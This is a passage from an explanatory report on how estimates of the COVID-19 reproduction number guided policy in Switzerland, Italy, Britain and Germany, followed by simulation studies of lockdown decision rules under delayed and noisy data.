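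| Correction | Daily checks used the latest available estimates | No automatic decision to reverse | Regions could check estimates in advance; a recalculation ended Lombardy's red zone |

Italy's scenarios for that week are consistent with a rule based on the lower end of the interval, but the central estimates would have led to the same classifications. Under such a rule, a region avoids stricter measures when its estimated R is only slightly above a threshold and very uncertain. This would not have helped Lombardy, where even the lower end, 1.38, was far above 1.25. Taking the interval into account would have mattered more in Switzerland, because Geneva's estimate of 1.03 was compatible with both growth and decline. The government would still have had to decide whether a canton with such an uncertain estimate should stay open.

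Requiring a high R to persist would not necessarily have prevented Lombardy's error either. The institute said that the problem had affected its estimates in more than one week, so the same problem could have produced a second high estimate. Checking the proportion of records without a clinical status would have been more useful, because that proportion was unusually high in Lombardy and the institute could see it before calculating R.

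Correction was in principle easier in Switzerland, because a canton could regain the exemption as soon as the latest seven estimates were all low enough. But the government changed the threshold and then abolished the exemption before Geneva could benefit. Lombardy's correction took effect within four days of the new data, but businesses had already lost a week of trade.

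## R in scientific advice in Britain and Germany

Unlike Switzerland and Italy, Britain and Germany did not tie their national restrictions to a fixed value of R. Advisers reported R or the growth rate alongside other figures, and ministers or local officials decided what to do. This makes the influence of any one estimate hard to trace, and some well-known accounts of it are only partly right.

### Britain's growth estimates in March 2020

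The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the official investigation into the country's pandemic response, published a planning document from early 2020 in which officials assumed an R0 of 2.4 and a doubling time of 4.6 days. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised ministers, assumed slower growth in the week before the first lockdown.

On 13 March SAGE realised that the UK had more cases than expected. *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) attributes this to a delay of five to seven days in data reaching the modellers. Correcting for the delay requires an estimate of how fast cases are growing. Figures that are six days old show half the current number of cases if cases double every six days, but only a quarter if they double every three. Underestimating growth therefore also leads to underestimating the current size of the epidemic.

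The estimate changed between 18 and 20 March. The table combines three sets of minutes, *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020) and *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020), with SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020).

| Date | Committee | Doubling time | R | Outlook for London's hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March | SAGE | 5 to 6 days (cases) | Not given | Not given |
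| 18 March | SAGE | 5 to 7 days (cases) | Not given | Intensive care could be full by early April |
| 20 March | SPI-M-O | 3 to 5 days (intensive care) | Above 2.4, possibly above 3 | Intensive care very likely to be over capacity by the end of March, even with new measures |
| 23 March | SAGE | 3 to 4 days (intensive care) | 2.6 to 2.8 | Cases could exceed capacity within 10 days |

The earlier doubling times are for cases and the later ones are for intensive care patients, so they are not strictly comparable. SPI-M-O warned that infections caught in hospital might be driving the rise in intensive care patients, in which case the epidemic outside hospitals could be growing more slowly. Later work supports the faster figure. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues estimated in *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (2021) that confirmed cases in European countries had doubled every three days on average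 before restrictions.

*Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?* (Peston, 2020) reports that Neil Ferguson, an Imperial College London modeller who sat on SAGE, gave a new "baseline" doubling time of 4.3 days on 17 March. A day later, SAGE still considered five to seven days reasonable.

On 23 March SAGE described R as "slightly higher" than before. The change in the doubling time was large, even though a rise in R from 2.4 to about 2.7 looks small. In two weeks, cases grow about sixfold if they double every 5.5 days and sixteenfold if they double every 3.5 days. The planning document paired an R of 2.4 with a doubling time of 4.6 days. With the generation intervals implied by that pairing, a doubling time of 3.5 days would give an R of about 2.8 to 3.2.

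### How much delay the wrong estimate caused

SAGE called for faster action before it revised its estimate of growth. On 16 March it advised more social distancing "as soon as possible", citing new data, including critical care capacity. On 18 March, when it still thought cases were doubling every five days or more, it advised closing schools nationally. Ministers therefore did not need the revised estimate to know that the situation was urgent.

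The blog julesandjames (2023) disputes this history. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser and the chair of SAGE, told the Inquiry that SAGE had wanted urgent and strict action from 16 March. The blog finds no evidence for this and argues that the revised doubling time made the policy change urgent. The minutes partly support both accounts. SAGE pressed for speed on 16 March, but it did not recommend ordering people to stay at home that day or on 18 March.

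Underestimating growth would still have made the deadline look further away. Suppose hospitals can take eight times as many intensive care patients as they have now. That allows three doublings, which take 16.5 days if patient numbers double every 5.5 days, and 10.5 days if they double every 3.5 days. The six-day difference is roughly the most time the error could have lost in this example. The forecasts for London moved by less, from early April to the end of March, although SPI-M-O was also much more certain than SAGE had been two days before.

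Other causes of delay had little to do with the doubling time. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) reports the conclusion of its chair, Heather Hallett, that the four governments of the UK had often done "too little, too late". Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* lists weak testing and surveillance, misleading assurances that the country was prepared, and a lack of urgency. Until 14 or 15 March, scientists had also advised waiting until the epidemic was nearer its peak before imposing restrictions, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*. With the right doubling time they would have expected the peak sooner, but the decision to wait for it was a separate judgement.

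The Inquiry also found that a lockdown might have been avoided if milder steps, such as isolating people with symptoms and their households, had begun before 16 March, as BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports. Most of the delay relevant to this finding came before the week when SAGE's growth estimates can be compared with SPI-M-O's.

The Inquiry's best-known figure is an estimate by Ferguson's team that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July, a reduction of 48%, if lockdown had begun on 16 March instead of 23 March (BMA, *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*). Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two critics of the Inquiry, object that it presents speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*).

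The figure depends on how fast infections were growing that week. Deaths in the first wave would be roughly proportional to the number of people infected when lockdown began. If infections had kept doubling every 3.5 days, they would have quadrupled in a week, and locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 75% of deaths. A reduction of 48% implies that infections only about doubled, presumably because people had already cut their contacts after the government's advice of 16 March. Nobody measured infections directly at the time, so modellers have to infer their growth from later hospital admissions and deaths. The 23,000 is an estimate of the deaths caused by a week's delay, and most of the reasons for that delay were not errors in the growth rate.

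### How SPI-M-O produced its range

From May 2020 the British government published a range for R every week. SPI-M-O based it on estimates from several research groups, whose methods differed in how up to date they could be. Pellis and colleagues describe three of the approaches:

| Approach | Main data | How recent the estimate was |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Cori and colleagues, used by several groups | Emergency calls, tests, hospital admissions or deaths | Average over a window of 5 to 28 days, plus the delay in the data |
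| Manchester/Oxford/Lancaster model | Hospital admissions, occupied beds and hospital deaths | One value for the last three weeks |
| Public Health England/Cambridge model | Deaths, antibody tests and data on contacts | Deaths up to about two weeks ago, then extended to the present with mobility data |

The Manchester/Oxford/Lancaster model allowed R to change on the dates of major interventions or clear changes in the data, and again three weeks before the latest data. Patients enter hospital about ten days after infection, so the latest R value depended mainly on infections between 21 and 10 days earlier. An estimate labelled as current was therefore about two weeks old on average.

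Fixing the dates when R can change makes an estimate more precise if the dates are right. New Zealand's official modellers did this in August 2021, assuming one value of R before Auckland's lockdown and another after it. Officials reported an R below 1 on 29 August. In the 2024 version of their study, Steyn and Parag used four estimators that made no such assumption, and none detected even a possible fall below 1 until two days later. The drawback of fixing the dates is that R can also change without a government announcement.

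SPI-M-O gave every model the same weight when combining the estimates. The standard statistical technique gives more weight to estimates with less stated uncertainty, but Steyn and Parag note that SPI-M-O could not rely on it because some models understated their uncertainty. For example, one model might give an R of 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another 1.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard technique would give the first model 25 times as much weight, for a combined R of 0.95, while equal weights would give 1.02. If the first model understates its uncertainty, the standard technique would suggest that the epidemic is shrinking when the evidence is unclear.

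Equal weighting gave a poor model as much influence as a good one, although SPI-M-O had no true value of R to rank them against. It also treated the models as independent expert opinions, even though several relied on the same kinds of hospital and death data.

The models also estimated R for different periods. If R has risen steadily from 0.8 to 1.2 over three weeks, a model that averages over the whole period gives 1.0 and one that estimates the current R gives 1.2. Their average, 1.1, is neither the current R nor the three-week average. SPI-M-O later dealt with this by reporting R for an earlier date, because not every group could estimate it for the present.

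On 10 May 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced a system of five alert levels, which would be set mainly from R and the number of cases and would guide how strict social distancing should be. He gave no value of R at which the level would change, so officials had to use their judgement both in setting the level and in choosing the restrictions.

That summer the government began to publish the growth rate as well. It measures how fast infections are changing per day, whereas R measures the change per generation of infection.

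### Checks of the British range

There is little evidence on how accurate the published range was, and most of it concerns the models used to produce the range. Pellis and colleagues show two fits of the Manchester/Oxford/Lancaster model, from 5 and 20 April 2020. The later fit, which used two more weeks of hospital data, changed the estimates of R for dates the first had already covered. The uncertainty in the estimates depended heavily on how many days of data had accumulated since the last date on which the model allowed R to change.

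Brockhaus and colleagues cite a comparison of British estimates from early October 2020 in which the models differed by more than the widths of their intervals, so at least some of those intervals must have been too narrow. A combined range that includes the disagreement between models should do better than the individual intervals. Checking how often it contained later estimates would require comparing each week's range with SPI-M-O's later estimates for the same dates, as was done for the German systems.

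### The June 2020 school letters

Pellis and colleagues claim that an R of 1.01 kept schools closed in Greater Manchester, as do Steyn and Parag. Both papers cite a newspaper report of 6 June 2020. The original source is a letter sent the day before by Jeanelle de Gruchy, director of population health in Tameside, one of Greater Manchester's ten boroughs.

In *Advice Note to Schools and Childcare Settings*, de Gruchy (2020) explained that she had supported a limited increase in pupil numbers from Monday 8 June, partly because R in the North West was then estimated at 0.73. At 2 p.m. on the Friday before, a new estimate put it at 1.01. "Because of this change in R", she strongly advised schools to delay wider opening until at least 22 June, so she could be more confident that R was "firmly below 1".

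The claim is therefore accurate for Tameside, with some qualifications. The letter was advice rather than an order, and schools remained open to vulnerable children and the children of key workers. The council also mentioned local infection rates and stretched health services in its public statement, according to *Coronavirus: North-west England schools delay reopening* (BBC News, 2020).

It is less accurate for Greater Manchester as a whole. Bury also asked head teachers to reconsider opening on 8 June, but This Is Lancashire described the borough as already one of the most prominent opponents of the government's plan. In Wigan, a school published another *Advice Note to Schools and Childcare Settings* (2020), dated 1 June, four days before the new estimate. It recommended waiting until at least 15 June to give the test-and-trace system a full 14-day cycle. After the new figure came out,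 Blackburn with Darwen, which is outside Greater Manchester, advised its 85 schools not to reopen, ITV News reported in *More schools shelve reopening plans amid concerns over virus spread* (2020).

Pellis and colleagues criticise the decision because the probability that R was above 1 was only 51%. But de Gruchy wanted assurance that R was firmly below 1, and the probability that it was below 1 at all was only 49%. The rise from 0.73 to 1.01 mattered more than the 0.01 by which the estimate exceeded 1. At an R of 0.73, infections halve in a little over two generations, while at 1.01 they do not fall.

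The stronger criticism is that the model had little direct evidence of such a change. For the latest two weeks, the modellers had to rely on mobility and school attendance data instead of deaths, and assumed that transmission would change in proportion to contacts. Pellis and colleagues later found that during the first wave the model had to offset part of the effect of mobility once data on deaths became available. This suggests that a rise in mobility in late May could have made the latest estimate of R too high.

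Other data supported this. An Office for National Statistics survey, which tested a sample of households, found that the number of people infected in England had halved in the second half of May, according to East Devon Watch's *Calls for local lockdowns as study finds R value above 1* (2020). Halving in about two weeks corresponds to an R of roughly 0.8 if the generation interval is four days. However, the survey excluded care homes and hospitals, and infections could have been rising in one region while falling nationally.

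Experts raised similar concerns about the Cambridge model in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to latest nowcast and forecast and regional R estimates*. Daniel Lawson, a statistician at the University of Bristol, warned that the estimates would be systematically wrong if people's behaviour had changed since the last data were collected. The epidemiologist Keith Neal pointed out that the model estimated more new infections than direct surveillance did.

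The number of infections gave a better reason for caution than R did. The model estimated 4,170 new infections a day in the North West, about a quarter of the 17,000 in England, although the region has only about 13% of England's population. In *COVID-19: R number increasing across England*, the MRC Biostatistics Unit (2020) noted that R was also around 1 in the South West, but that the region had relatively few infections.

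A model based on deaths would also have been slow to detect any harm from reopening. Children rarely become severely ill with COVID-19, so infections could spread in schools for some time before deaths rose among older relatives. Waiting for R to fall firmly below 1 before opening schools made sense, but the estimate was poorly suited to deciding soon afterwards whether to close them again.

### Arguments over a single headline number

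Pellis and colleagues accept that R has advantages for public communication because its meaning and its threshold of 1 are easy to explain. A doubling time is easy to understand while cases are rising fast but becomes awkward when growth is near zero. It is 69 days at growth of 1% a day and almost two years at 0.1%, and it becomes a halving time when cases fall. The growth rate has a clear threshold at zero, but Pellis and colleagues consider a rate harder to communicate than a number.

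They nevertheless argue that no single number should guide policy. R does not show the size of an epidemic or the differences between groups, it depends on the model, and it can be misleading just after a major change. Their Cambridge model estimated that R in London fell from 2.5 to below 0.5 at the first lockdown. Infections in the model dropped at once, rose again, and took about three days to start declining at the rate that an R below 0.5 implies.

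Even an accurate R leaves out information needed to plan a reopening. Pellis and colleagues give the example of two epidemics with the same R and the same hospital admissions, where one has twice as many infections but half the risk of hospitalisation. If R is 0.8, and 10% of people are immune in the smaller epidemic and 20% in the larger, then without that immunity the restrictions would give an R of 0.89 in the smaller and 1.0 in the larger. The two populations would therefore respond differently if immunity faded or restrictions ended.

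Pellis and colleagues recommend reporting at least one measure of the current state of the epidemic, such as hospital occupancy, and one of its trend. They consider it partly a political question how to combine the two when they conflict. This is a convincing case against deciding on R alone, but R could still be the measure of trend reported to the public. The choice between R and the growth rate for public reporting depends on which people understand better, and Pellis and colleagues argue from experience rather than from tests of public understanding.

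### Two values of R in Bavaria

One disadvantage of R as a public message is that two values may not be comparable. On 27 October 2020 Markus Söder, the premier of Bavaria, said that R in his state was 0.57. In response, opposition politicians called for looser restrictions. But RKI reported an R of 0.9 for Bavaria the same day. According to Brockhaus and colleagues, the state's health office later explained that Söder's number came from HZI. The authorities followed both sources but did not always say which one they were quoting.

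Much of the gap came from the assumed generation interval, which was four days at RKI and averaged 10.3 days at HZI. With an interval of exactly four days, an R of 0.9 means infections fall by about 2.6% a day. For the same decline, the formula R = 1 + rT with HZI's average gives an R of about 0.73. The generation interval can therefore explain roughly half the difference. The rest must come from other choices, such as the data each institute used and the period over which it averaged.

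The two estimates are much closer when expressed as growth rates. By the same formula, HZI's R of 0.57 implies that infections were falling by about 4% a day, compared with 2.6% for RKI's estimate. But someone who assumed a four-day generation interval would have taken 0.57 to mean a fall of 13% a day. If Söder had quoted the daily decline instead of R, the choice of institute would have made less difference to the debate.

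Neither figure strongly supported loosening restrictions. Both reflected transmission under the measures then in force, and both were far below the COVID-19 Simulator's national estimates of R for that week, which were above 1. Germany began its partial lockdown six days later.

### Why Germany's national rules used incidence

In May 2020 the German federal and state governments agreed that a district should tighten restrictions if it recorded more than 50 new cases per 100,000 people in seven days. They based the figure on how many cases local health offices could be expected to trace. In April 2021 a federal law imposed restrictions automatically in districts that had been above 100 for three consecutive days.

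Incidence had practical advantages over R for rules of this kind. Brockhaus and colleagues point out that case counts have their own problems but are observed data, while R has to be estimated. Two institutes using the same case reports will calculate the same incidence but may get different values of R, as happened in Bavaria.

Incidence also works better than R in small areas. A district of 100,000 people at the threshold of 50 has only 50 cases in a week. If the infection pressure is also 50, the method of Cori and colleagues gives an R of about 1.0 with a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 1.3, even without reporting delays or overdispersion. A rule based on R would often have closed or reopened such a district by chance. Unlike R, the threshold of 50 cases was also directly related to the health office's workload.

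The main weakness of incidence is that it doesn't show whether an epidemic is growing or shrinking. A district with 40 cases per 100,000 that is doubling every week will have 80 a week later, while one with 60 that is halving will have 30. Under a threshold of 50, the second district would face restrictions first. Expanded testing also raises reported incidence even when infections aren't rising, whereas a one-off expansion distorts R only temporarily.

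## Simulated decisions with delayed and noisy data

Researchers can rerun simulated epidemics with faster data or a different decision rule, which is impossible for the Swiss and British decisions of 2020. In these simulations, the rule imposes or lifts restrictions based only on late and incomplete case counts. How well a rule performs depends largely on how fast infections grow during the wait for evidence.

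### The price of delay

If infections double every D days, they grow by a factor of 2^(d/D) during a delay of d days. During a ten-day delay, they grow 4-fold if they double every five days and about 10-fold if they double every three days.

Restrictions then have to last longer to undo the growth. A delay of d days with a doubling time of D days adds d/D doublings, and each takes one halving to reverse. If infections halve every ten days under restrictions, a ten-day delay with a five-day doubling time adds 20 days of restrictions before infections return to their starting level.

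van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, show how much the order of restrictions matters. They simulated COVID-19 in British Columbia for 125 days under three policies with the same average level of restriction. All three started and ended with the same number of infected people, but the totals in between were very different.

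| Policy | Infected people, added up over all days |
|---|---|
| Constant restrictions | 48,516 |
| Loose first, then strict | 95,174 |
| Strict first, then loose | 34,821 |

### Acting on an uncertain estimate

Acting early also means acting on weak evidence. Suppose a restriction costs C whether or not infections are growing, and averts a loss of L if they are. If p is the probability that infections are growing, acting costs C and waiting has an expected cost of p × L. Acting has the lower expected cost when p is greater than C/L.

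This cost-loss rule is a special case of one in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data* (Parag, Lambert and colleagues, 2025). The threshold in that paper is the extra cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of that cost and the extra cost of a missed action. Here a false alarm wastes C and a missed action costs L − C more than acting, so the threshold is again C/L.

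Take a restriction that costs 20 and would avert a loss of 100, a ratio of 0.2. The estimate of R is 0.97, and its errors follow a normal distribution. The decision then depends on the standard deviation:

| Standard deviation of R | Probability that R is above 1 | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of acting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.16 | 16 | 20 | Wait |
| 0.08 | 0.35 | 35 | 20 | Act |

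If the true standard deviation is 0.08 but the agency reports 0.03, a government that follows the rule will wait, at an expected cost of 35 instead of 20. Many of the estimators tested on simulated epidemics were at least this overconfident. Overconfidence can also lead the government to act when it should wait. With a ratio of 0.8 and an estimate of 1.03, the probability of growth is 84% if the standard deviation is 0.03, but only 65% if it is 0.08.

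The standard deviation affects the decision unless the ratio is 0.5. A rule that compares the central estimate with 1, as the Swiss exemption did in December 2020, therefore treats a needless restriction and a missed one as equally harmful.

The cost-loss rule assigns the same loss to an R of 1.01 as to an R of 1.5, and it doesn't account for how many people are infected. It also treats the decision as a one-off, although officials can usually revisit it the next week. *Control fast or control smart* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2018) points out that later data allow better forecasts and better-targeted measures, and that an outbreak may die out without any intervention. Officials have to weigh these benefits of waiting against the harm from further spread.

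In the example with a 35% probability of growth, suppose one more week of data would show whether the epidemic is growing. The government could wait and impose the restriction only if it was. The expected cost of waiting would be 0.35 × (20 + the cost of a week's extra spread), which is less than 20 if the extra spread costs less than about 37. So waiting can be the better choice even when the simple rule favours acting.

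A week of data rarely shows whether R is above or below 1 when it is close to 1. The evidence comes quickly when R is far above 1, but a week's delay then allows many more infections.

### Why noisy data delay starting more than stopping

Parag and colleagues calculated how late a government acts if it waits for reported cases to cross a threshold meant for infections. Let τ be the reporting delay, ρ the share of infections reported, and r the daily growth rate. Then

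lag when infections are growing = τ + ln(1/ρ) / r

lag when infections are shrinking = τ − ln(1/ρ) / |r|

If half of all infections are reported, each five days late, and infections double every five days, reported cases cross the threshold ten days after infections do. If infections are instead halving every five days, both cross the threshold on the same day, because under-reporting makes cases fall below it five days earlier and the reporting delay makes them fall below it five days later.

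That cancellation occurs only if officials don't know what share of infections is reported. If they know that surveillance finds half of infections, they can halve the threshold, and the lag becomes five days in both directions.

Independently of this, reporting delays create a similar asymmetry in estimates of R. They remove more information when an epidemic is growing than when it is shrinking, because the most recent days have the fewest reports and, during growth, the most infections. Suppose 80% of last week's cases and 20% of this week's have been reported. If the infection pressure rose from 100 to 200, the reports contain (80 + 40) / 300, or 40%, of the information about R that complete data would. If it fell from 200 to 100, they contain (160 + 20) / 300, or 60%. In simulations based on COVID-19, Parag and colleagues found that this share was about a third as large during growth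 as during decline.

They then used an algorithm to decide when to lock down and reopen. Realistic delays and under-reporting postponed the start of lockdown by two to four weeks, but its end by less than a week. With the parameters of Ebola, which spreads more slowly, the start was four to five weeks late and the end one to two weeks late.

Like Parag and Donnelly in 2022, the researchers conclude that governments may need to act before the evidence is strong, but they add that governments can wait for the data before relaxing restrictions. The better reason to accept weaker evidence is that waiting adds to the loss when infections double every few days. Noise alone does not justify it, since the threshold in the researchers' own rule depends only on costs.

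### A rule that looks ahead

The algorithm in those simulations came from Beregi and Parag (2025), in *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time*. They simulated epidemics with a renewal model in which R is 3.5 without restrictions and the generation interval averages 6.5 days, as estimated for COVID-19. The algorithm could choose between three levels of restriction:

| Level | R | Cost per day |
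|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 3.5 | 0 |
| Social distancing | 1.75 | 0.01 |
| Full lockdown | 0.7 | 0.15 |

Only full lockdown makes infections fall. With this generation interval, they double about every 2.9 days without restrictions and halve about every 13 days in lockdown. Each day of delay in locking down an unrestricted epidemic therefore adds growth that takes between four and five days of lockdown to reverse.

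In this version of the renewal model, a restriction changes R only for people infected after it begins. Those infected earlier still infect others at the old rate, so infections keep rising for a few days after a lockdown starts. Beregi and Parag chose this to reflect the gradual effect of real restrictions.

Once a week, the algorithm estimates R from the last five days of reported cases and works out what R would be without the current restrictions. It then simulates the next 12 days many times under each of the three levels and picks the one with the lowest expected cost. With I for daily infections, the cost of each day is

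0.00026 × |I − 5,000| + cost of the restriction + 5 if I is above 7,500.

Costs count for 5% less with each day further ahead. The target of 5,000 infections a day represents a load that hospitals could manage.

With these weights, the algorithm strongly avoids high peaks, because one day above 7,500 infections is penalised as heavily as 33 days of lockdown. The formula also penalises infections below the target as heavily as infections above it. A day with 4,000 infections incurs a penalty of 0.26 for the deviation alone, more than a day of lockdown does, which can lead the algorithm to let infections rise again. A government that preferred fewer infections would need a lower target or a different formula.

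With perfect data, infections stayed near the target but fluctuated around it, since the algorithm had only three options and could change them only once a week. Beregi and Parag then added one problem at a time:

- With a mean reporting delay of seven days, restrictions came late, which led to higher peaks and wider swings.
- With 30% of infections reported, reported cases stayed near the target but true infections were well above it. Reported cases of 5,000 a day would correspond to about 16,700 infections. Random variation in reporting also sometimes made the epidemic look controlled when it wasn't.
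- With perfect data but a review only every 14 days, the swings also grew, much as they did with a reporting delay.

The share of days spent at each level of restriction was similar whether the data were perfect, delayed or under-reported. The worse results came from restricting at the wrong times, not from restricting too little overall.

Delays and underreporting did more harm together than separately. With a mean delay of 10.5 days and about 30% of infections reported, cases overshot the target about fivefold under weekly review and tenfold under fortnightly review. For Ebola, the overshoot was about threefold under weekly review and fourfold under fortnightly review, so reviewing less often did much less harm there.

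### Comparison with a trigger and a fixed cycle

Beregi and Parag compared the algorithm with two simpler rules. The first imposed a full lockdown when reported cases passed 2,500 a day and lifted it when they fell below 1,500. The second ignored the data and alternated 45 days of lockdown with nine days without restrictions. They simulated 1,000 epidemics for each of 24 combinations of average delay and variability, with average delays from 3.5 to 21 days.

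The algorithm's restrictions cost less than those of either alternative, and it generally controlled infections better than the trigger. Its advantage over the fixed cycle disappeared once the mean delay reached about 10.5 to 14 days, depending on how much the delays varied. Variable delays did less harm than uniform ones with the same mean, because some reports arrived early. When delays varied a great deal, the algorithm remained cost-effective at every mean delay tested.

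The limit matters because COVID-19 infections typically took about ten days to appear in case reports. However, the algorithm used the late reports without nowcasting or estimating infection dates, and such corrections might let it tolerate longer delays. On the other hand, the simulated restrictions began as soon as the algorithm chose them, whereas governments need time to announce and enforce theirs.

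With a nearly uniform 21-day delay, infections peaked at 100 to 1,000 times the target for COVID-19 but only four to five times for Ebola. The delay formula explains much of this difference. At a doubling time of 2.9 days for COVID-19, 21 days of unrestricted growth multiplies infections by about 150. With the Ebola parameters, infections double about every 10.6 days, so the same delay multiplies them by about four.

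The comparison favours the algorithm in some ways. It makes its projections with the same model that generates the epidemics, and it is given the generation interval and the average effect of each restriction. It could also use low-cost social distancing, whereas the trigger and the cycle switched between full lockdown and no restrictions. Some of its savings may therefore come from this middle option rather than from its projections.

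Beregi and Parag did test two surprises, a new variant that raised R without restrictions from 3.5 to 4.5 and random variation in the effects of restrictions. The algorithm kept the epidemic under control in both tests, though the random variation sometimes caused larger peaks. Lockdown could still stop the variant because it cut R to 20% of its unrestricted value, from 4.5 to 0.9. A variant with an unrestricted R above 5 would have kept spreading even in full lockdown.

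### The case for ignoring the data

Bin, Cheung and colleagues (2021), in *Post-lockdown abatement of COVID-19 by fast periodic switching*, proposed fixed cycles much shorter than the one in that comparison, such as one open day followed by six days of lockdown every week. They argued that uncertain data, long delays and exponential growth make it very hard to time lockdowns from measurements, and that badly timed lockdowns can cause new waves. A fixed cycle avoids this problem and lets businesses plan ahead.

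When the cycle is short, the epidemic behaves almost as if R were constant at its average over the cycle. In one of their simulations, R was 2.404 on open days and 0.42 in lockdown. The averages for a weekly cycle are:

| Open days per week | Average R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.27 |

In the simulations, cycles with two open days a week kept the epidemic under control, but cycles with three did not. Longer cycles with the same proportion of open days did worse because infections had more time to grow before each lockdown.

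According to *Estimating the generation interval from the incidence rate, the optimal quarantine duration* (2022), repeated lockdowns succeed only if each one lasts longer than the mean generation interval plus its standard deviation, so that few people are still infectious when they return to normal activity. With the generation interval that Beregi and Parag used, that minimum would be about ten days, which is too long for a weekly cycle. This condition is harder to meet than Bin and colleagues', which requires only that the average R is below 1, even if some people are still infectious on the next open day.

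A cycle of opening and lockdown can fail if its designers misjudge how people will behave. Bin and colleagues tested two open days followed by 12 days of lockdown. The cycle worked if lockdown reduced transmission by at least about 66%, but failed at 62.5%. It also worked when mixing on open days rose by 80%, but not when it doubled.

They therefore added a slow correction based on data. It starts from full lockdown and compares infections in the two most recent cycles. The next cycle gets one more open day if growth has clearly slowed, one fewer if it has clearly sped up, and the same number otherwise. The correction brought the epidemic under control in both of the cases where the fixed cycle had failed, but with a two-week cycle it took about ten weeks to settle on a number of open days.

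A single lockdown with planned start and end dates also needs little data once it is under way, but choosing the dates requires a good estimate of growth. Underestimating growth makes the deadline look further away than it is, as happened in Britain in March 2020. If a government schedules a lockdown 25 days ahead because it thinks infections double every five days, but they double every three, the lockdown will start with ten times as many infections as planned. Beregi and Parag note that studies of one-off interventions have also found that timing is critical and delay is harmful.

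### The case for using imperfect data

van Heusden and colleagues argue that a government can respond to data without predicting the epidemic accurately or even knowing R. Their rule compares the logarithm of hospital cases with the logarithm of a target. If e(t) is the target minus the current value, the change in permitted activity is

K₁ × e(t) + K₂ × (sum of all past values of e).

The first term responds to the current gap and the second to gaps that persist. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 100 to 200 cases counts the same as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000. As with R, under-reporting therefore doesn't distort the trend if the share of infections detected stays constant.

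Across 400 simulations, R without restrictions ranged from 1.04 to 5.18, and the average delay before hospital admission ranged from 4 to 28 days. The rule could change restrictions every two weeks, and it kept infections below 550 in every simulation after the first two months. Under a policy fixed in advance, infections exceeded 13,500 in about 40% of the simulations.

The rule still worked with average delays of 14 days, at which Beregi and Parag's algorithm could do worse than a fixed cycle. One likely reason is that the rule could adjust restrictions in small steps, while the algorithm chose between three levels. Van Heusden and colleagues also made the rule respond more cautiously when delays were longer, which prevents overreaction but can't make up for late information. In a simulated outbreak, cutting the delay from 14 days to two reduced the number of infected people, summed over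 all days, by 80% and the restrictions needed by 6.7%. Updating restrictions every four weeks instead of every one or two caused infections to swing up and down.

The slow correction proposed by Bin and colleagues also relies on data, so the disagreement with them is mainly about how quickly restrictions should respond. If the effects of restrictions are well known and delays are long, there is a good case for a fixed cycle with slow corrections. That case is weaker for a fast-spreading variant, because infections can grow a great deal before the cycle is corrected.

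### Why R alone is a poor switch

None of these rules imposes restrictions whenever R is above 1 and lifts them whenever it is below 1. Critics of such a rule point out that R doesn't measure the size of an epidemic. Suppose one region has 10 infections a day and an R of 1.2, while another has 10,000 and an R of 0.9. With a four-day generation interval, the first region would have about 36 infections a day after four weeks and the second about 4,800. The rule would restrict the first region and reopen the second.

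The number of people infected also determines how risky an activity is. If one person in 100 is infectious, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 50 randomly chosen diners in a restaurant is infectious. If one in 10,000 is infectious, the chance is 0.5%, even though R could be the same in both cases.

The critics add that an R of 3 would matter little in a place such as Taiwan or New Zealand while it had almost no infections. This is true only if there are no infections or contact tracers stop new outbreaks quickly. At an R of 3 and a four-day generation interval, 10 infections a day grow to about 22,000 a day in four weeks. A rule based only on the current number of infections would respond to this danger too late.

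A rule can combine level and trend by asking where infections will be when a restriction takes effect. Suppose hospitals can cope with 8,000 infections a day, and 15 days pass between an infection and the start of any restriction it prompts. The government should then act when the latest estimate of daily infections reaches 8,000 / 2^(15/D):

| Doubling time | Growth in 15 days | Level at which to act |
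|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 2-fold | 4,000 |
| 5 days | 8-fold | 1,000 |
| 3 days | 32-fold | 250 |

This is a simple version of Beregi and Parag's projection, and it still depends on a good estimate of growth. If the government thinks infections double every five days but they double every three, it will act at 1,000 infections and they will reach 32,000, four times what hospitals can manage. The government could allow for this error by using the fastest plausible growth rate, but that would cause more false alarms.

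Requiring a signal to persist reduces false alarms but takes time. Suppose a weekly indicator gives a false alarm in 10% of weeks when infections are stable, and detects a real rise in 80% of weeks. The table compares acting on one positive week with waiting for two in a row, if the weekly results are independent:

| Rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a real rise |
|---|---|---|
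| One positive week | 10 weeks | 9 days |
| Two in a row | 110 weeks | 20 days |

The second rule prevents most false alarms but detects a real rise 11 days later. If R is 1.1 and the generation interval is four days, infections grow by about 30% in those 11 days. If infections double every five days, they grow more than fourfold. It therefore makes sense to require persistence when growth is slow and waive it when growth is fast. Daily estimates of R that share most of their data, like those in the Swiss rule, provide much less protection against false alarms than independent weekly results.

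Separate thresholds for imposing and lifting restrictions also prevent rapid switching. Beregi and Parag's trigger imposed lockdown at 2,500 cases a day but lifted it only at 1,500. If cases halve every 13 days, they take about ten days to fall from the first threshold to the second, so this stability requires each lockdown to last at least that long.

The rule of van Heusden and colleagues accounts for persistence without a waiting period, because small gaps add up until they change the restrictions. When they simulated a fall in compliance after 50 days, this rule brought infections back to the target, while a version that responded only to the current gap let infections settle at a higher level. With only a limited set of restrictions available, the number of infected people, added up over all days, was 85% higher under the version that used only the current gap.

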